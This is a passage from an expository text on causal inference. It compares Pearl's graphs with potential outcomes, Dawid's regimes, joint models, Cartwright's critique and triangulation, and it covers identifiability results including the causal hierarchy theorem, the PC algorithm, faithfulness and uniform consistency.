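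The tar graph is in the same position, even though it has no arrow from smoking to cancer. Any table of smoking, tar and cancer with no empty cells fits it exactly, including tables from a world in which smoking is harmless. A bigger survey of the same three variables therefore could not refute it. Someone who doubts the graph has to look for the gene or find a way to change the amount of tar in people's lungs.

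## Frameworks that drop Pearl's diagrams but keep assumptions

Estimating just the effect of smoking on cancer with the tar graph required assumptions about every possible arrow between four variables. Many statisticians and economists would rather not assume that much. Others think Pearl's notation is unnecessary, or doubt his general assumptions about how causes behave. None of these critics thinks causal conclusions can be drawn from data alone.

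### Potential outcomes

The main alternative starts from potential outcomes, written as Y(1) with the drug and Y(0) without it. Jerzy Neyman introduced them for randomised experiments in 1923, and Donald Rubin extended them to observational studies in 1974. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) explain in *Causal Inference* that this approach turns causal inference into a missing-data problem.

Two assumptions connect the potential outcomes to the observed data. *Consistency* means that the outcome we observe for a person who took the drug is her Y(1). It fails if the treatment comes in several versions with different effects. *No interference* means that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome, which is often false for vaccines.

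The assumption that replaces the graph is *unconfoundedness*, which Wang and colleagues call ignorability. It holds that among people with the same measured variables, treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes:

T ⊥ Y(t) | Z, for t = 0 and t = 1.

Suppose again that Z is age. Of the 100 people under sixty who did not take the drug, 80 recovered. Unconfoundedness implies that about 70 of the 100 would have recovered with it, because 70 per cent of the under-sixties who took it recovered. Nothing in the table can confirm this, since none of those 100 people took the drug.

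The adjustment formula then follows in three steps:

P(Y(t) = 1) = Σ_z P(Y(t) = 1 | z) P(z)
= Σ_z P(Y(t) = 1 | t, z) P(z)
= Σ_z P(Y = 1 | t, z) P(z).

The first line averages over ages, the second uses unconfoundedness and the third uses consistency. There must also be some takers and some non-takers at every age. The answer is −10 points, as it was with the graph. An analyst who believes the blood-pressure story would assume that treatment is independent of the potential outcomes without holding anything fixed, and would get +15. Choosing between these two independence assumptions replaces the choice between two graphs in Pearl's framework.

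Wang and colleagues point out that unconfoundedness usually concerns one treatment and one outcome, while a structural causal model with independent background factors implies something about the effect of every variable in it. In their example of a job-training programme, education and motivation affect both enrolment and later employment. To estimate the programme's effect, an economist who has measured education and motivation needn't decide which one causes the other.

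### Why economists rarely draw graphs

Rubin and the economists influenced by him put most of their effort into finding out how people came to receive a treatment. Suppose a college gives a scholarship to every applicant who scores at least 50 on an entrance test. Applicants who scored 49 and 50 are probably very similar, so a jump in later earnings at 50 is good evidence of the scholarship's effect. The economist has to assume that earnings would otherwise change smoothly with the score, and that applicants can't manipulate their scores to just reach 50. She can partly check the second assumption by looking for an unusually large number of 50s. She doesn't need a diagram of everything that affects earnings, but her estimate applies only to people near the cutoff.

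The economist Guido Imbens gave several reasons for this preference in a 2020 review. Economists often rely on assumptions that arrows don't express. For instance, when a lottery only encourages people to enrol in a programme, they may assume that it never discourages anyone from enrolling. Supply and demand determine prices and quantities together, which is hard to represent in a graph without loops. Imbens also found few convincing applied studies that depended on a large graph, and thought economists would seldom believe the assumptions of no direct effect that its missing arrows represent.

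Pearl accepts potential outcomes as a language for asking questions, but in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference* (Pearl, 2000) he says that assumptions such as unconfoundedness are hard to understand in that language because they are "a few steps removed" from how people think about causes. He recommends stating the assumptions as a diagram and the question in potential outcomes. Someone judging whether taking the drug is unrelated to Y(0) among people of the same age would probably start by listing things that affect both, which would give her most of a graph.

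He was harsher in *Comments on "The Tale Wagged by the DAG"* (Pearl, 2018), where he called economists' selection of variables to adjust for "still a black magic". That criticism seems fair when an economist takes a dozen control variables from a survey and declares the treatment unconfounded, but it is much less fair to the scholarship study, where the college's rule determined who was treated.

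### Dawid and the outcomes nobody sees

The statistician Philip Dawid objects to potential outcomes themselves. In a 2000 article, he argued that we can never observe both of a person's potential outcomes, so we can't check assumptions about how the two are related, even though our conclusions may depend on those assumptions. He also thought it fatalistic to suppose that everyone has a fixed pair of responses.

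He distinguished two questions about aspirin. One is "I have a headache. Will it help if I take aspirin?" The other is "My headache has gone. Is it because I took aspirin?" Suppose that in a large trial 50 per cent of headaches clear within half an hour with aspirin and 30 per cent without. These figures answer the first question, with a benefit of 20 points. But they fit both of these populations:

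| | Clears either way | Clears only with aspirin | Clears only without | Clears neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population A | 30% | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| Population B | 0% | 50% | 30% | 20% |

Among people who took aspirin and whose headache cleared, aspirin was responsible for the relief in 40 per cent of cases in population A and in all cases in population B. A bigger trial wouldn't help tell the two populations apart.

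Dawid instead compares *regimes*, the different ways in which treatment can come about. In the drug example, people choose for themselves in one regime, everybody takes the drug in another and nobody does in the third. His assumptions concern which probabilities stay the same across regimes. Under the age story, the mix of ages is the same in all three, and so is the recovery rate for people of a given age and drug status. Under the blood-pressure story, the recovery rate for a given drug status stays the same, but the share of people with normal pressure would rise from 50 per cent when people choose to 75 per cent if everybody took the drug. He can draw these assumptions as a diagram with an extra node for the regime. They are all about frequencies that somebody could observe by running the other regimes, but nobody can test them with data from the first regime alone.

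Pearl replied that Dawid's second question has empirical content too. If aspirin worked for someone last time, we can ask whether it will help with her next headache. Researchers could withhold aspirin next time from the people who recovered with it. About 60 per cent would recover anyway in population A, and none in population B. This test assumes that people's responses stay the same from one headache to the next, which Pearl calls testable in principle. He compared Dawid's restriction to banning division to avoid dividing by zero.

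The reply works for recurrent headaches, but not for a patient who died after an operation, because nobody can repeat his case. Lawyers and relatives still ask whether the operation killed him. Pearl's framework lets them state that question precisely, though the answer may depend on an assumption that no study of that patient could test.

The philosopher who reviewed *The Book of Why* for Boston Review attacked Pearl from the other side, arguing that nobody can think causally without counterfactuals. If I know that dropping a glass lamp would break it, and I don't drop it, I must accept that it would have broken if I had. That is true of the lamp, whose response is nearly certain, but populations A and B have identical intervention effects and different counterfactuals.

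### One joint model for two worlds

The statistician Andrew Gelman has complained that Pearl and his colleagues take statistical problems and end up "complicating them by wrapping them in a causal structure". In the blog post *Causal inference* (2019), he recommends starting from a hypothetical experiment. A researcher studying whether exercise affects lung cancer would imagine a trial that assigns exercise levels at random, then ask how the people who exercise in the real data differed beforehand from those who don't. Gelman criticised an article's claim that controlling for smoking would close the back-door path. Smoking affects lung cancer so strongly that a small error in measuring it could swamp any effect of exercise, and an arrow in a causal diagram doesn't show how well anyone measured the variable. He added that graphs can be useful and that he was objecting to that article's advice.

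One commenter pointed out that the recipe doesn't account for *instruments*, variables that precede treatment and affect the outcome only through it. Adjusting for an instrument can worsen the bias from a hidden confounder, and an analyst can't tell from the data which variables are instruments. Gelman answered that his approach doesn't imply adjusting for them. But then the analyst needs some causal knowledge to recognise them, whether or not she draws it as a diagram. Pearl also joined the discussion and compared inferring causes from data without assumptions to squaring the circle.

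Mlodozeniec and colleagues develop Gelman's side of the argument into a full method. They hold that ordinary probability is enough for causal inference if the analyst writes down one joint distribution over every situation she cares about. In their aspirin example, Z is the headache's initial severity, T the dose and Y the duration:

T = Z^a ε_T and Y = (Z^b / T^c) ε_Y,

where the ε terms are random noise. A positive c means that aspirin shortens headaches. For one of their plots they set a = 1.5, b = 2.68 and c = 1, with standard deviations on the log scale of 0.15 for severity and 0.07 for the noise in the dose. The slope of log duration on log dose in the observed data is then

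b × (1.5 × 0.15²) / (1.5² × 0.15² + 0.07²) − c ≈ 1.63 − 1 = 0.63.

People who take 10 per cent more aspirin therefore have headaches about 6 per cent longer.

To find out what would happen if somebody assigned the dose, the analyst adds a second set of variables, Z\*, T\* and Y\*, for a world in which that happens. The joint model is

p(θ) × ∏ᵢ p_θ(zᵢ) p_θ(tᵢ | zᵢ) p_θ(yᵢ | zᵢ, tᵢ) × p_θ(z\*) q(t\*) p_θ(y\* | z\*, t\*).

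The product over i describes the people in the survey, and the last three terms describe the new world. Both parts contain the same unknown parameters, θ, so we can use the survey to learn about the new world, where nobody has yet collected data. Probability theory then implies that the expected duration in the new world is proportional to (t\*)^−c, so with c = 1 a 10 per cent higher dose shortens headaches by about 9 per cent.

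The causal assumptions concern what the two worlds share. Mlodozeniec and colleagues assume that severity has the same distribution in both, and that duration depends on severity and dose in the same way. An analyst could instead assume that the worlds share p(y | t), the relation between dose and duration with severity left out. Her model would also be a proper joint distribution and would fit the survey just as well, but it would predict that assigning more aspirin makes headaches longer. Neither the survey nor the rules of probability favour one model over the other. A reader would reject the second model because she knows that severity influences the dose people choose.

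The method drops the notation but keeps the assumptions. Mlodozeniec and colleagues acknowledge that answering causal questions takes significant modelling assumptions, and they attribute most of the disagreement to the word "statistical", which Pearl often reserves for associations among observed variables. Pearl had conceded something similar in his reply to Dawid. He wrote that many problems about the effects of causes can be solved without counterfactuals, just as some of his colleagues could prove theorems of trigonometry without imaginary numbers, but he saw no reason to give up the tool. Mlodozeniec and colleagues don't ask anyone to give up do(·) either. They regard it as shorthand for a particular way of sharing, and do-calculus as a set of shortcuts.

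Writing everything out shows that we must choose which background factors stay the same in a counterfactual. Suppose a friend tells you how much aspirin she took before an exam and how long her headache lasted, and you wonder whether a larger dose would have ended it in time. The noise in Y might reflect her weight and general health, which would have been the same with a larger dose, but it might also reflect random variation in the tablets, which would not. Pearl's definition of a counterfactual keeps all the background factors the same. In the 800-person example, that gave a one-third chance that the young patient who failed to recover on the drug would have recovered without it. If her background factor was luck on the day, it should be drawn again, and her chance would be 80 per cent.

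### Cartwright's objections

All these methods assume that somebody can change how people get treated without changing the other mechanisms. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright doubts that this is generally true. She agrees with Pearl that causal conclusions need causal premises, which she sums up as "no causes in, no causes out", but she rejects the idea that a few general assumptions hold for causes everywhere.

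One of these is faithfulness. Suppose that in the blood-pressure story the drug were weaker, and raised the share of patients with normal pressure from 25 to 45 per cent instead of 75. The improvement in pressure would add 10 points to the recovery rate, and the toxic side effect would subtract 10. The rate would be 42.5 per cent with or without the drug, although the drug would still affect recovery at each level of blood pressure. An algorithm that assumed faithfulness and no hidden common causes would identify blood pressure as a collider, implying that recovery causes normal pressure and that the drug has no effect on recovery by any route.

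Pearl's defence is that exact cancellation is an unlikely coincidence, since the association would reappear if the share rose to 46 per cent. Cartwright answers that people often aim for cancellation. A doctor may add a second medicine to offset harm from the first, and a thermostat keeps a house at the same temperature however hard the boiler has to work. Near-cancellation can also mislead, because a finite sample may not distinguish a weak association from none. James Robins and Larry Wasserman have studied this problem mathematically.

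She also criticizes *modularity*, the assumption that each mechanism can change separately, which Pearl calls autonomy. In her example of a carburettor, the shape of one chamber determines several of the relations between air and fuel. Reshaping the chamber to alter one relation alters others too, so replacing a single equation describes a change that nobody could make.

Pearl's general answer is that counterfactuals let scientists imagine conditions "without specifying the physical means by which these conditions are established". This makes do(x) well defined in any model that has equations, but it doesn't show that the result would match an experiment, which is what a doctor or a minister wants to know. If a government made the drug compulsory, some people might stop trusting their doctors and recover less often at every age, and the −10 would no longer apply. The analyst has to judge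 that risk from knowledge of the case.

Cartwright thinks experiments require such knowledge too. She and the economist Angus Deaton have argued that randomised trials deserve no special status, because the best method depends on the question and on what is already known. Pearl welcomed this conclusion in *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials* (Pearl, 2018), but was puzzled by how they described the alternatives to trials.

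### The epidemiologists' dispute of 2016

In 2016 the *International Journal of Epidemiology* published two attacks on the growing influence of potential outcomes and causal graphs. In *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016) mainly opposed the idea that a causal question must refer to a specific intervention that humans could carry out to be well defined. Some epidemiologists had said that "the effect of obesity on death" is too vague, because losing weight by diet, exercise or liposuction might have different effects. Vandenbroucke and colleagues replied that exercise is vague in the same way, since running and boxing may have different effects, and so may sprints of 100 and 200 metres. Sometimes the means hardly matters, as with drugs that lower blood pressure by different routes but bring largely the same benefit.

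They also thought the approach undervalued evidence that looks weak in isolation. In the 1950s, the geneticist and statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that some inherited trait might cause both smoking and lung cancer, as in the tar example. The idea failed because lung cancer rates had risen steeply within a few decades, and a gene can't spread through a population that fast. A time trend is poor evidence that smoking causes cancer, but this one was very good evidence against the main rival explanation. The argument needs no causal graph, but it does need prior theory about how quickly genes spread.

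*The tale wagged by the DAG* (Krieger and Davey Smith, 2016) criticised directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) themselves. One example is pellagra, a disease common among children in orphanages in the American South in the early twentieth century. The leading theories blamed germs or contaminated food. Joseph Goldberger noticed that staff who ate the same corn mush stayed healthy because they also ate other foods. He proposed that the children's diet lacked something, an explanation that no graph of orphans, institutions and germs could have suggested. The missing substance turned out to be niacin (vitamin B3).

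In place of a single formal method, Krieger and Davey Smith recommend *inference to the best explanation*, which means comparing rival hypotheses by how well they explain all the evidence, and *triangulation*, which means combining studies that are likely to be wrong for different reasons. Several kinds of study suggest that smoking in pregnancy lowers birthweight:

- Fathers' smoking has much less association with birthweight than mothers' smoking, although both should reflect a family's circumstances.
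- Babies tend to be lighter than their siblings if the mother smoked during only one of the pregnancies.
- A genetic variant linked to heavier smoking goes with lighter babies, but only among mothers who smoke.
- Trials that helped pregnant women to smoke less led to heavier babies.

A hidden confounder would have to be oddly versatile to produce all four results.

In their reply, *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt (2017) denied that the approach requires interventions that people could carry out. They said it needs reasonably specific hypothetical interventions, and that a mutation a person might not have inherited is specific enough. They drew a single graph containing all the pellagra hypotheses and agreed that it could not pick the right one, since a graph records background knowledge and nobody claims it supplies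 any. Pearl made the same point in his 2018 comment, adding that it would be a disaster if models produced information their makers had not put in. He also objected that inference to the best explanation has never been stated in precise terms, and that even simple cases of combining evidence from different populations require his framework.

The formal side has the stronger argument about graphs. Krieger and Davey Smith had also complained about how graphs explain why low-birthweight babies survive more often if their mothers smoke. The usual explanation is that birthweight is a collider, a variable affected by both smoking and other causes. A non-smoker's low-birthweight baby must be small for some other reason, perhaps a birth defect, which may be far more dangerous. Krieger and Davey Smith preferred a biological account, severe random damage early in development, but Daniel and colleagues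 pointed out that this is an instance of the same explanation.

The critics' objections to the numerical estimates are stronger. In their response, *FACEing reality* (2017), Krieger and Davey Smith call the assumptions behind most applications "nothing short of heroic", since "no unmeasured confounding" also requires that researchers measured every confounder without error. Gelman raised the same worry about smoking. Any fault in a single study's assumptions carries over to its estimate, whereas the birthweight evidence would still hold if any one of its four parts failed. That evidence supports the conclusion that smoking lowers birthweight, but doesn't settle by how much.

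### The frameworks side by side

| Framework | Form of its assumptions | What it lets data decide |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl's graphs | Missing arrows; mechanisms that can change separately | The size of any effect the graph identifies; whether the independences it implies hold |
| Potential outcomes | Unconfoundedness given measured variables; consistency; no interference | The size of one effect |
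| Design-based studies | How people came to be treated, such as a lottery or cutoff | The effect among the people the design covers; partial checks on the design |
| Dawid's regimes | Probabilities that stay the same however treatment comes about | The effects of actions, but not what caused a past outcome |
| One joint model | Which parameters and variables the observed and altered worlds share | The values of the shared parameters |
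| Cartwright | Causal knowledge of the particular system | Effects within that system, if its parts can change separately |
| Triangulation | Different studies are unlikely to err in the same direction | Which rival explanations survive; often the direction of an effect, less often its size |

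## Proofs about what observational data can settle

All of these frameworks need causal assumptions, but the people who use them disagree about how many. Since about 1990, researchers have tried to prove what observational data can settle without any assumptions and how much each assumption adds.

### Different causes, identical observations

The most general result is the *causal hierarchy theorem*, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. Informally, knowing everything about one rung of Pearl's ladder is almost never enough to determine the next. Complete observational data would leave some effects of interventions unknown, and the results of every possible experiment would leave some counterfactuals unknown.

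Formally, two models agree on a rung if they imply the same answer to every question on that rung. A rung *collapses* onto a lower one, relative to the true model, if every model that agrees with the true one on the lower rung also agrees with it on the higher rung. If acting collapsed onto seeing, an analyst could fit any causal model that reproduced the observed distribution and use it to calculate the correct effects of interventions. The theorem is that the set of models for which any collapse occurs has Lebesgue measure zero, in a suitable encoding of all models over the same variables.

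Lebesgue measure extends length, area and volume to any number of dimensions. A line across a square contains infinitely many points but has no area, so a point chosen at random from the square has probability zero of being on the line. The models with a collapse likewise have measure zero. In one of them, X is a coin flip and Y is an exact copy of X, so experiments settle every counterfactual about the two variables. Real mechanisms aren't chosen at random, and some do copy their inputs exactly, so a scientist can't infer from "almost never" how often she will meet an exception.

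Observational data alone never determine the effect of an intervention. The table could, for example, come from a model in which each of the 800 people has one of eight hidden types, and the type alone fixes Z, whether the person takes the drug and whether they recover. If 210 people have the type "Z = 1, takes the drug, recovers", 90 have the type "Z = 1, takes the drug, does not recover", and so on through the cells, the model reproduces the table exactly. In this model the drug has no effect on anyone, so 50 per cent would recover whether everybody took it or nobody did. The table is therefore compatible with an effect of 0 as well as −10 and +15.

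The same construction works for any model in which an experiment would reveal some effect. It builds a rival model in which one hidden factor drives every variable, so the observations are the same but there are no effects. If the true model has no effects, the proof adds one that observation can't reveal. In Bareinboim and colleagues' example, treatment and recovery are two unrelated coin flips. In a rival model, a quarter of people would recover only if treated, but those people never take the treatment. Both models produce the same observed figures, but in the rival model, treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50 to 75 per cent.

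Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result for causal inference. The theorem compares the true model with every other model over the same variables, however contrived the hidden factors. They cite causal graphs and faithfulness as assumptions that can make an effect computable by excluding some of those models.

### Chains, forks and colliders

A causal graph implies independences through the *Markov assumption*. Once we hold a variable's direct causes fixed, it is independent of everything it does not itself affect. Faithfulness adds that there are no other independences. With both assumptions, an analyst can work backwards from independences to graphs. For three variables with no direct link between A and C, the possibilities are these:

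| Structure | A and C | A and C, holding B fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, A → B → C | associated | independent |
| Reversed chain, A ← B ← C | associated | independent |
| Fork, A ← B → C | associated | independent |
| Collider, A → B ← C | independent | associated |

Observational data can distinguish the collider from the other three graphs, but not those three from each other. They are *Markov equivalent*, which means they imply the same independences. Tom Verma and Pearl proved that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they join the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders among triples whose outer variables are not joined. The three graphs for the 800 people join every pair, so they are also equivalent.

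Equivalent graphs can imply very different effects for the same intervention. Bareinboim and colleagues give a pair of chains in which each variable copies its predecessor with some chance of error. With an error rate of 10 per cent, if A is a coin flip, B copies A and C copies B, then setting A to 1 makes C equal 1 in 82 per cent of cases, since both copies must be right or both wrong. If C is the coin flip instead, B copies C and A copies B, then setting A has no effect on C, which equals 1 in 50 per cent of cases. Both chains produce the same observed frequencies and the same independences.

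### Running the PC algorithm

Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, the Carnegie Mellon group whose theory resembled Pearl's, turned this reasoning into algorithms. Their book *Causation, Prediction, and Search* describes the best known of these, the PC algorithm, which is named after Peter and Clark. The algorithm assumes the Markov condition, faithfulness and no unmeasured common causes.

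Suppose an analyst has daily data on the season, whether it rained, whether a sprinkler ran and whether the pavement was wet. In truth, it rains on 80 per cent of days in the rainy season and 20 per cent in the dry season. A timer runs the sprinkler on 10 per cent of days in the rainy season and 50 per cent in the dry season, regardless of the day's weather. The pavement is wet if it rained or the sprinkler ran. With enough data, the algorithm goes as follows.

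1. It joins every pair of variables with a line, which makes six lines.
2. It looks for pairs that are independent with nothing held fixed. There are none. Even season and pavement are associated, because the pavement is wet on 82 per cent of days in the rainy season and 60 per cent in the dry season.
3. It tests each pair again, holding one other variable fixed. Rain and sprinkler are independent within each season, so it erases their line and records "season" as the variable that separated them.
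4. It holds two variables fixed. Season and pavement are independent once we know about both rain and sprinkler, so it erases that line too and records both variables.
5. It looks for colliders. Rain and sprinkler are no longer joined, but both are joined to the pavement, which was not needed to separate them. The pavement must therefore be a collider, and the lines become rain → pavement ← sprinkler.

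Two lines remain without arrowheads, season–rain and season–sprinkler. They can't both point at season, because season would then be a collider, and holding it fixed would not have separated rain from sprinkler. That leaves three possibilities: season causes both, rain causes season and season causes sprinkler, or sprinkler causes season and season causes rain. The data don't rule out the last two, though anyone who knows what the variables mean would choose the first. *Causation, Prediction, and Search* has a section on incorporating background knowledge, and here a single fact about time order would settle both directions.

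Now suppose the gardener resets the timer to 20 per cent in the rainy season and 80 per cent in the dry season. The pavement is then wet on 84 per cent of days all year round. Season affects the pavement by two routes that cancel out, much as in Cartwright's thermostat example, so season and pavement are independent. In step 2 the algorithm erases the line between them without holding any other variable fixed. In step 5 it treats rain as a collider between season and pavement, so wet pavement appears to cause rain. It also still finds that rain wets the pavement.

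In this case, the contradiction reveals the failure. An analyst could also check whether other sets of variables separate season from pavement. Since the two are independent both with nothing fixed and with rain and sprinkler fixed, she should leave the directions of the arrows undecided. *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference* shows that adapting standard procedures to a weaker faithfulness assumption also makes them more robust when the ordinary assumption is true. But some violations produce no contradiction. If a cancellation makes two variables independent and nobody has measured anything else, the data look just like data from two unrelated variables.

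### Using the shape of the noise

Independence tests can't determine the causal direction between a single pair of variables, because A → B and B → A are Markov equivalent. Other methods can, by assuming something about the form of the mechanism. The first well-known one was LiNGAM, the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, which Shohei Shimizu and colleagues introduced in 2006. It assumes that each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus independent noise, that the noise is not Gaussian, and that there are no hidden common causes.

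For example, let X and the noise E be independent, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let Y = X + E, so that Y is −2, 0 or 2. If an analyst guesses that X causes Y and predicts Y from X, the remainder is E, which is independent of X, as the model requires. If she guesses that Y causes X, her best linear prediction of X is Y/2. The remainder is then 0 when Y is 2 or −2, and either 1 or −1 when Y is 0. It is uncorrelated with Y but still depends on Y, so the model with Y as the cause is wrong.

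If X and E both followed bell curves, the remainder would be independent of the predictor in both directions, and the data would fit either causal direction. In 2008 Patrik Hoyer and colleagues showed that a curved relationship usually reveals the direction even then, provided the noise is still added to the effect. Jonas Peters and Peter Bühlmann later showed that the direction can also be identified in a linear system with bell-curve noise if all the noise terms have the same variance.

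These assumptions are substantial, even though none is specific to the subject under study. Whether noise is additive depends on the scale of measurement, so noise that is additive for income may not be additive for the logarithm of income. A hidden common cause can also invalidate the inference. Often neither direction then leaves an independent remainder, which is a warning, but a small sample may not reveal the dependence. These methods therefore replace knowledge of the particular case with an assumption about the mathematical form of its mechanisms, which an analyst can partly check.

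### The dispute over hidden common causes

In 1996 the statistician David Freedman and the philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that the Carnegie Mellon programme's theorems did not extract causes from associations, because the causal content was already in the assumption that a graph with the right properties had generated the data. They also doubted the programme's applications, objecting that in an example on education and fertility in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, the full output of the search implied that a woman's race and religion caused her region of residence.

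Their logical point is correct, and the hierarchy theorem later made it precise. But it applies to every method of causal inference, including randomised trials, which also rest on assumptions, so the important question is whether the Markov and faithfulness assumptions are easier to defend than the subject-matter knowledge they replace. James Robins and Larry Wasserman addressed this question in 1999.

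In *The Impossibility of Inferring Causation from Association Without Background Knowledge*, Robins and Wasserman did not dispute that the algorithms give correct results in the limit of infinite data. They objected that this result relies on an unstated assumption that the probability of "no unmeasured common causes" is positive and not small relative to the sample size. They argued that epidemiologists and social scientists believe the world contains so many potential confounders that at least one of them very likely affects both variables.

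Suppose a researcher finds no association between X and Y. Either there is no hidden common cause and X has no effect, or a hidden cause and a real effect cancel. With 10,000 people, the cancellation need only be accurate to about one part in 100 to go undetected, so it has a probability of very roughly 1 in 100 among the confounded cases. If she thought beforehand that the chance of no confounding was 1 in 1,000, cancellation is still about ten times as likely. With 100 million people, the cancellation would have to be accurate to about one part in 10,000, and no confounding would be about ten times as likely instead. The evidence against confounding grows with sample size, but slowly enough for a reasonable prior belief to outweigh it in any study she could afford.

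Glymour, Spirtes and Thomas Richardson replied in the same year, questioning whether scientists in general hold, or ought to hold, the prior beliefs in the theorem. Their objection has some force, because the chance of a hidden common cause differs greatly between, say, survey answers about lifestyle and readings from an isolated machine. But if the defence depends on the kind of case, someone must know which kind it is. In 2003, Spirtes and Scheines agreed with Robins and Wasserman that which priors are more reasonable depends on subject-matter knowledge.

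Wasserman puts the objection more bluntly in undated lecture notes titled *Causal Inference*, where he calls causal discovery "statistically impossible despite the large number of papers on the topic". He considers three variables, X, Y and Z, in known time order. All are associated with one another, but X and Z become independent once we hold Y fixed. A discovery algorithm concludes that Y causes Z and that no hidden factor affects both, because such a factor would make Y a collider between X and the factor, and holding Y fixed would then make X and Z dependent. Wasserman describes this as concluding that "there are no confounding variables in the Universe", which he thinks should be a hint that something is wrong.

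The joke exaggerates, since the pattern rules out hidden causes only for particular pairs of variables, and one could still affect both X and Y. But he is right that an ordinary survey seldom justifies such a strong conclusion. Exact independence between X and Z would be surprising if there were confounding, but no finite sample can show that the independence is exact.

### How much data is enough

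Robins, Scheines and colleagues turned this into a theorem about sample size in *Uniform consistency in causal inference* (2003), which distinguishes two guarantees. A test is *pointwise consistent* if, for each possible truth, its chance of a wrong conclusion falls towards zero as the sample grows. It is *uniformly consistent* if a single sample size is large enough to make that chance small for every possible truth in which the effect has at least a given size. If a test is only pointwise consistent, a researcher may never know whether the current sample is large enough.

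In their example, X is the number of cigarettes someone smokes in a year, Y is a later measure of disease and Z stands for all common causes, which nobody has observed. All three are scaled to have variance 1, and

X = aZ + noise, Y = bX + cZ + noise.

The correlation between smoking (X) and disease (Y) is b + ac. With a = 0.9, b = 0.72 and c = −0.8, it is zero, even though raising smoking by one standard deviation raises disease by 0.72. Faithfulness excludes this case as a coincidence, but it allows c = −0.79, where the correlation is 0.009. In a sample of 10,000, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.01, so a researcher would usually detect no correlation and conclude that smoking is harmless. She could detect 0.009 with 100,000 people, but if c were −0.799, the correlation would be 0.0009 and she would need millions. For any sample size, there is a faithful model with the same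 large effect and a correlation too small to detect reliably.

Robins and colleagues proved that if there may be hidden common causes, no test avoids this problem, and no valid confidence interval for the effect shrinks to the right answer. Measuring more variables doesn't help while other hidden causes remain possible. The problem also arises without hidden causes if the time order is unknown. A procedure can reliably settle the direction of the last arrow in a graph like that of rain, sprinkler, wet pavement and slippery pavement, but only in the pointwise sense.

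Randomisation allows uniformly consistent tests, and so does measuring all the confounders if they take only a few values. If they are continuous or take very many values, a researcher who has measured all of them must still assume something more, such as that recovery changes smoothly with age. Flexible machine-learning methods build in assumptions of this kind. Robins and colleagues add that stepwise regression, which drops variables with small coefficients, also relies on faithfulness, so the problem isn't limited to researchers who use causal graphs.

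The obvious remedy is to assume that near-cancellations don't occur either. *Strong faithfulness* requires every correlation that the graph allows to be nonzero to exceed some threshold in absolute value, whether or not other variables are held fixed. Markus Kalisch and Bühlmann proved in 2007 that, under such an assumption, the PC algorithm is uniformly consistent for sparse graphs with normally distributed noise.

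Caroline Uhler and colleagues showed in 2013 that assuming there are no near-cancellations can rule out most models. Exact cancellations form surfaces of measure zero in the space of models, but near-cancellations form slabs around those surfaces, which have volume. If a drug affects recovery directly with strength c and through blood pressure with strength ab, its total effect is c + ab. When a, b and c are drawn at random between −1 and 1, this total lies within 0.1 of zero in about one draw in ten. Larger systems have many more ways for cancellation to occur. There are 6 combinations of a pair of variables and a set of others to hold fixed when there are three variables, and 11,520 when there are ten. In graphs with many arrows, the slabs can take up most of the space, so the assumption that finite samples require may be false for most models, even though ruling out only exact cancellations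 looks harmless.

Weaker assumptions can be enough. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects* (Spirtes and Zhang, 2014) obtains uniform consistency for linear models with Gaussian noise by restricting only triangles of variables that are all joined to one another. The association across a strong arrow in a triangle must be at least a fixed fraction of the arrow's strength. This condition would exclude the smoking example with c = −0.79 if Z had been measured, but it would not help with an unmeasured Z.

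The usual defence of faithfulness is that learning is impossible without some such assumption and that this one fails only on a negligible set of models. Hanti Lin objects that needing an assumption is no reason to believe it, so in 2018 he and Jiji Zhang asked how well a learning method could do assuming only the Markov condition. No method converges on the true equivalence class for every possible model, but they ranked methods by how widely and how evenly they converge. They proved that any method that achieves the best attainable kind of convergence must succeed at least wherever faithfulness holds.

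This gives an analyst a reason to use an algorithm that works on faithful models as her general policy for learning, even if she doesn't believe the world is faithful. It doesn't give her a reason to believe a particular graph after 10,000 observations. If she acts on that graph, she still faces the problem in the smoking example, however she justifies the algorithm.

### How much information is missing

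*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) counts the extra bits needed to describe the results of interventions once the observed distribution is known. One of its constructions amounts to a circuit with one master switch, ten relays and ten lamps. Every relay follows the switch, and a lamp lights if the switch and all the relays wired to it are on. In normal operation, everything is on together or off together. Each of the 100 possible wires between relays and lamps can be present or absent, so 2¹⁰⁰ different circuits look identical to an observer. Specifying one of them takes about 100 bits, and no number of observations provides any of those bits.

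Ten experiments supply them all, because switching off one relay shows which lamps depend on it. In the worst case, at least ten different settings are needed. With n variables, the gap can grow in proportion to n².

Emadi then computes how far each assumption closes the gap.

| What the analyst knows or assumes | Extra bits still needed, in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the observations, in circuits like the one above | About n²/4 |
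| Faithfulness, and every combination of values sometimes occurs | About log₂(n!), or 22 bits for ten variables |
| The full graph, independent noise, and every combination of values sometimes occurs | A constant, however many variables there are |
| The graph, but with hidden common causes | n/2 in his construction |

The faithfulness figure comes from systems in which every variable is joined to every other, so there are no independences to use. The 800-person table is one such system. Its three variables have six possible causal orders, and the graph for each one fits the data. Most real systems have missing arrows, so their data usually leave fewer causal possibilities open. The circuit is also extreme, because its relays never fail on their own. If they sometimes did, each fault would act as a small accidental experiment, and an observer who knew that relays come before lamps could work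 out the wiring from a long enough record.

In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) extend Sosa and Betancourt's result for a single effect to a whole range of interventions. They prove that if two models fit the same observations but disagree about 40 per cent of the possible interventions, any learner that only observes must be wrong about at least 20 per cent of the interventions under at least one of the two models. They call this limit the *observational floor*.

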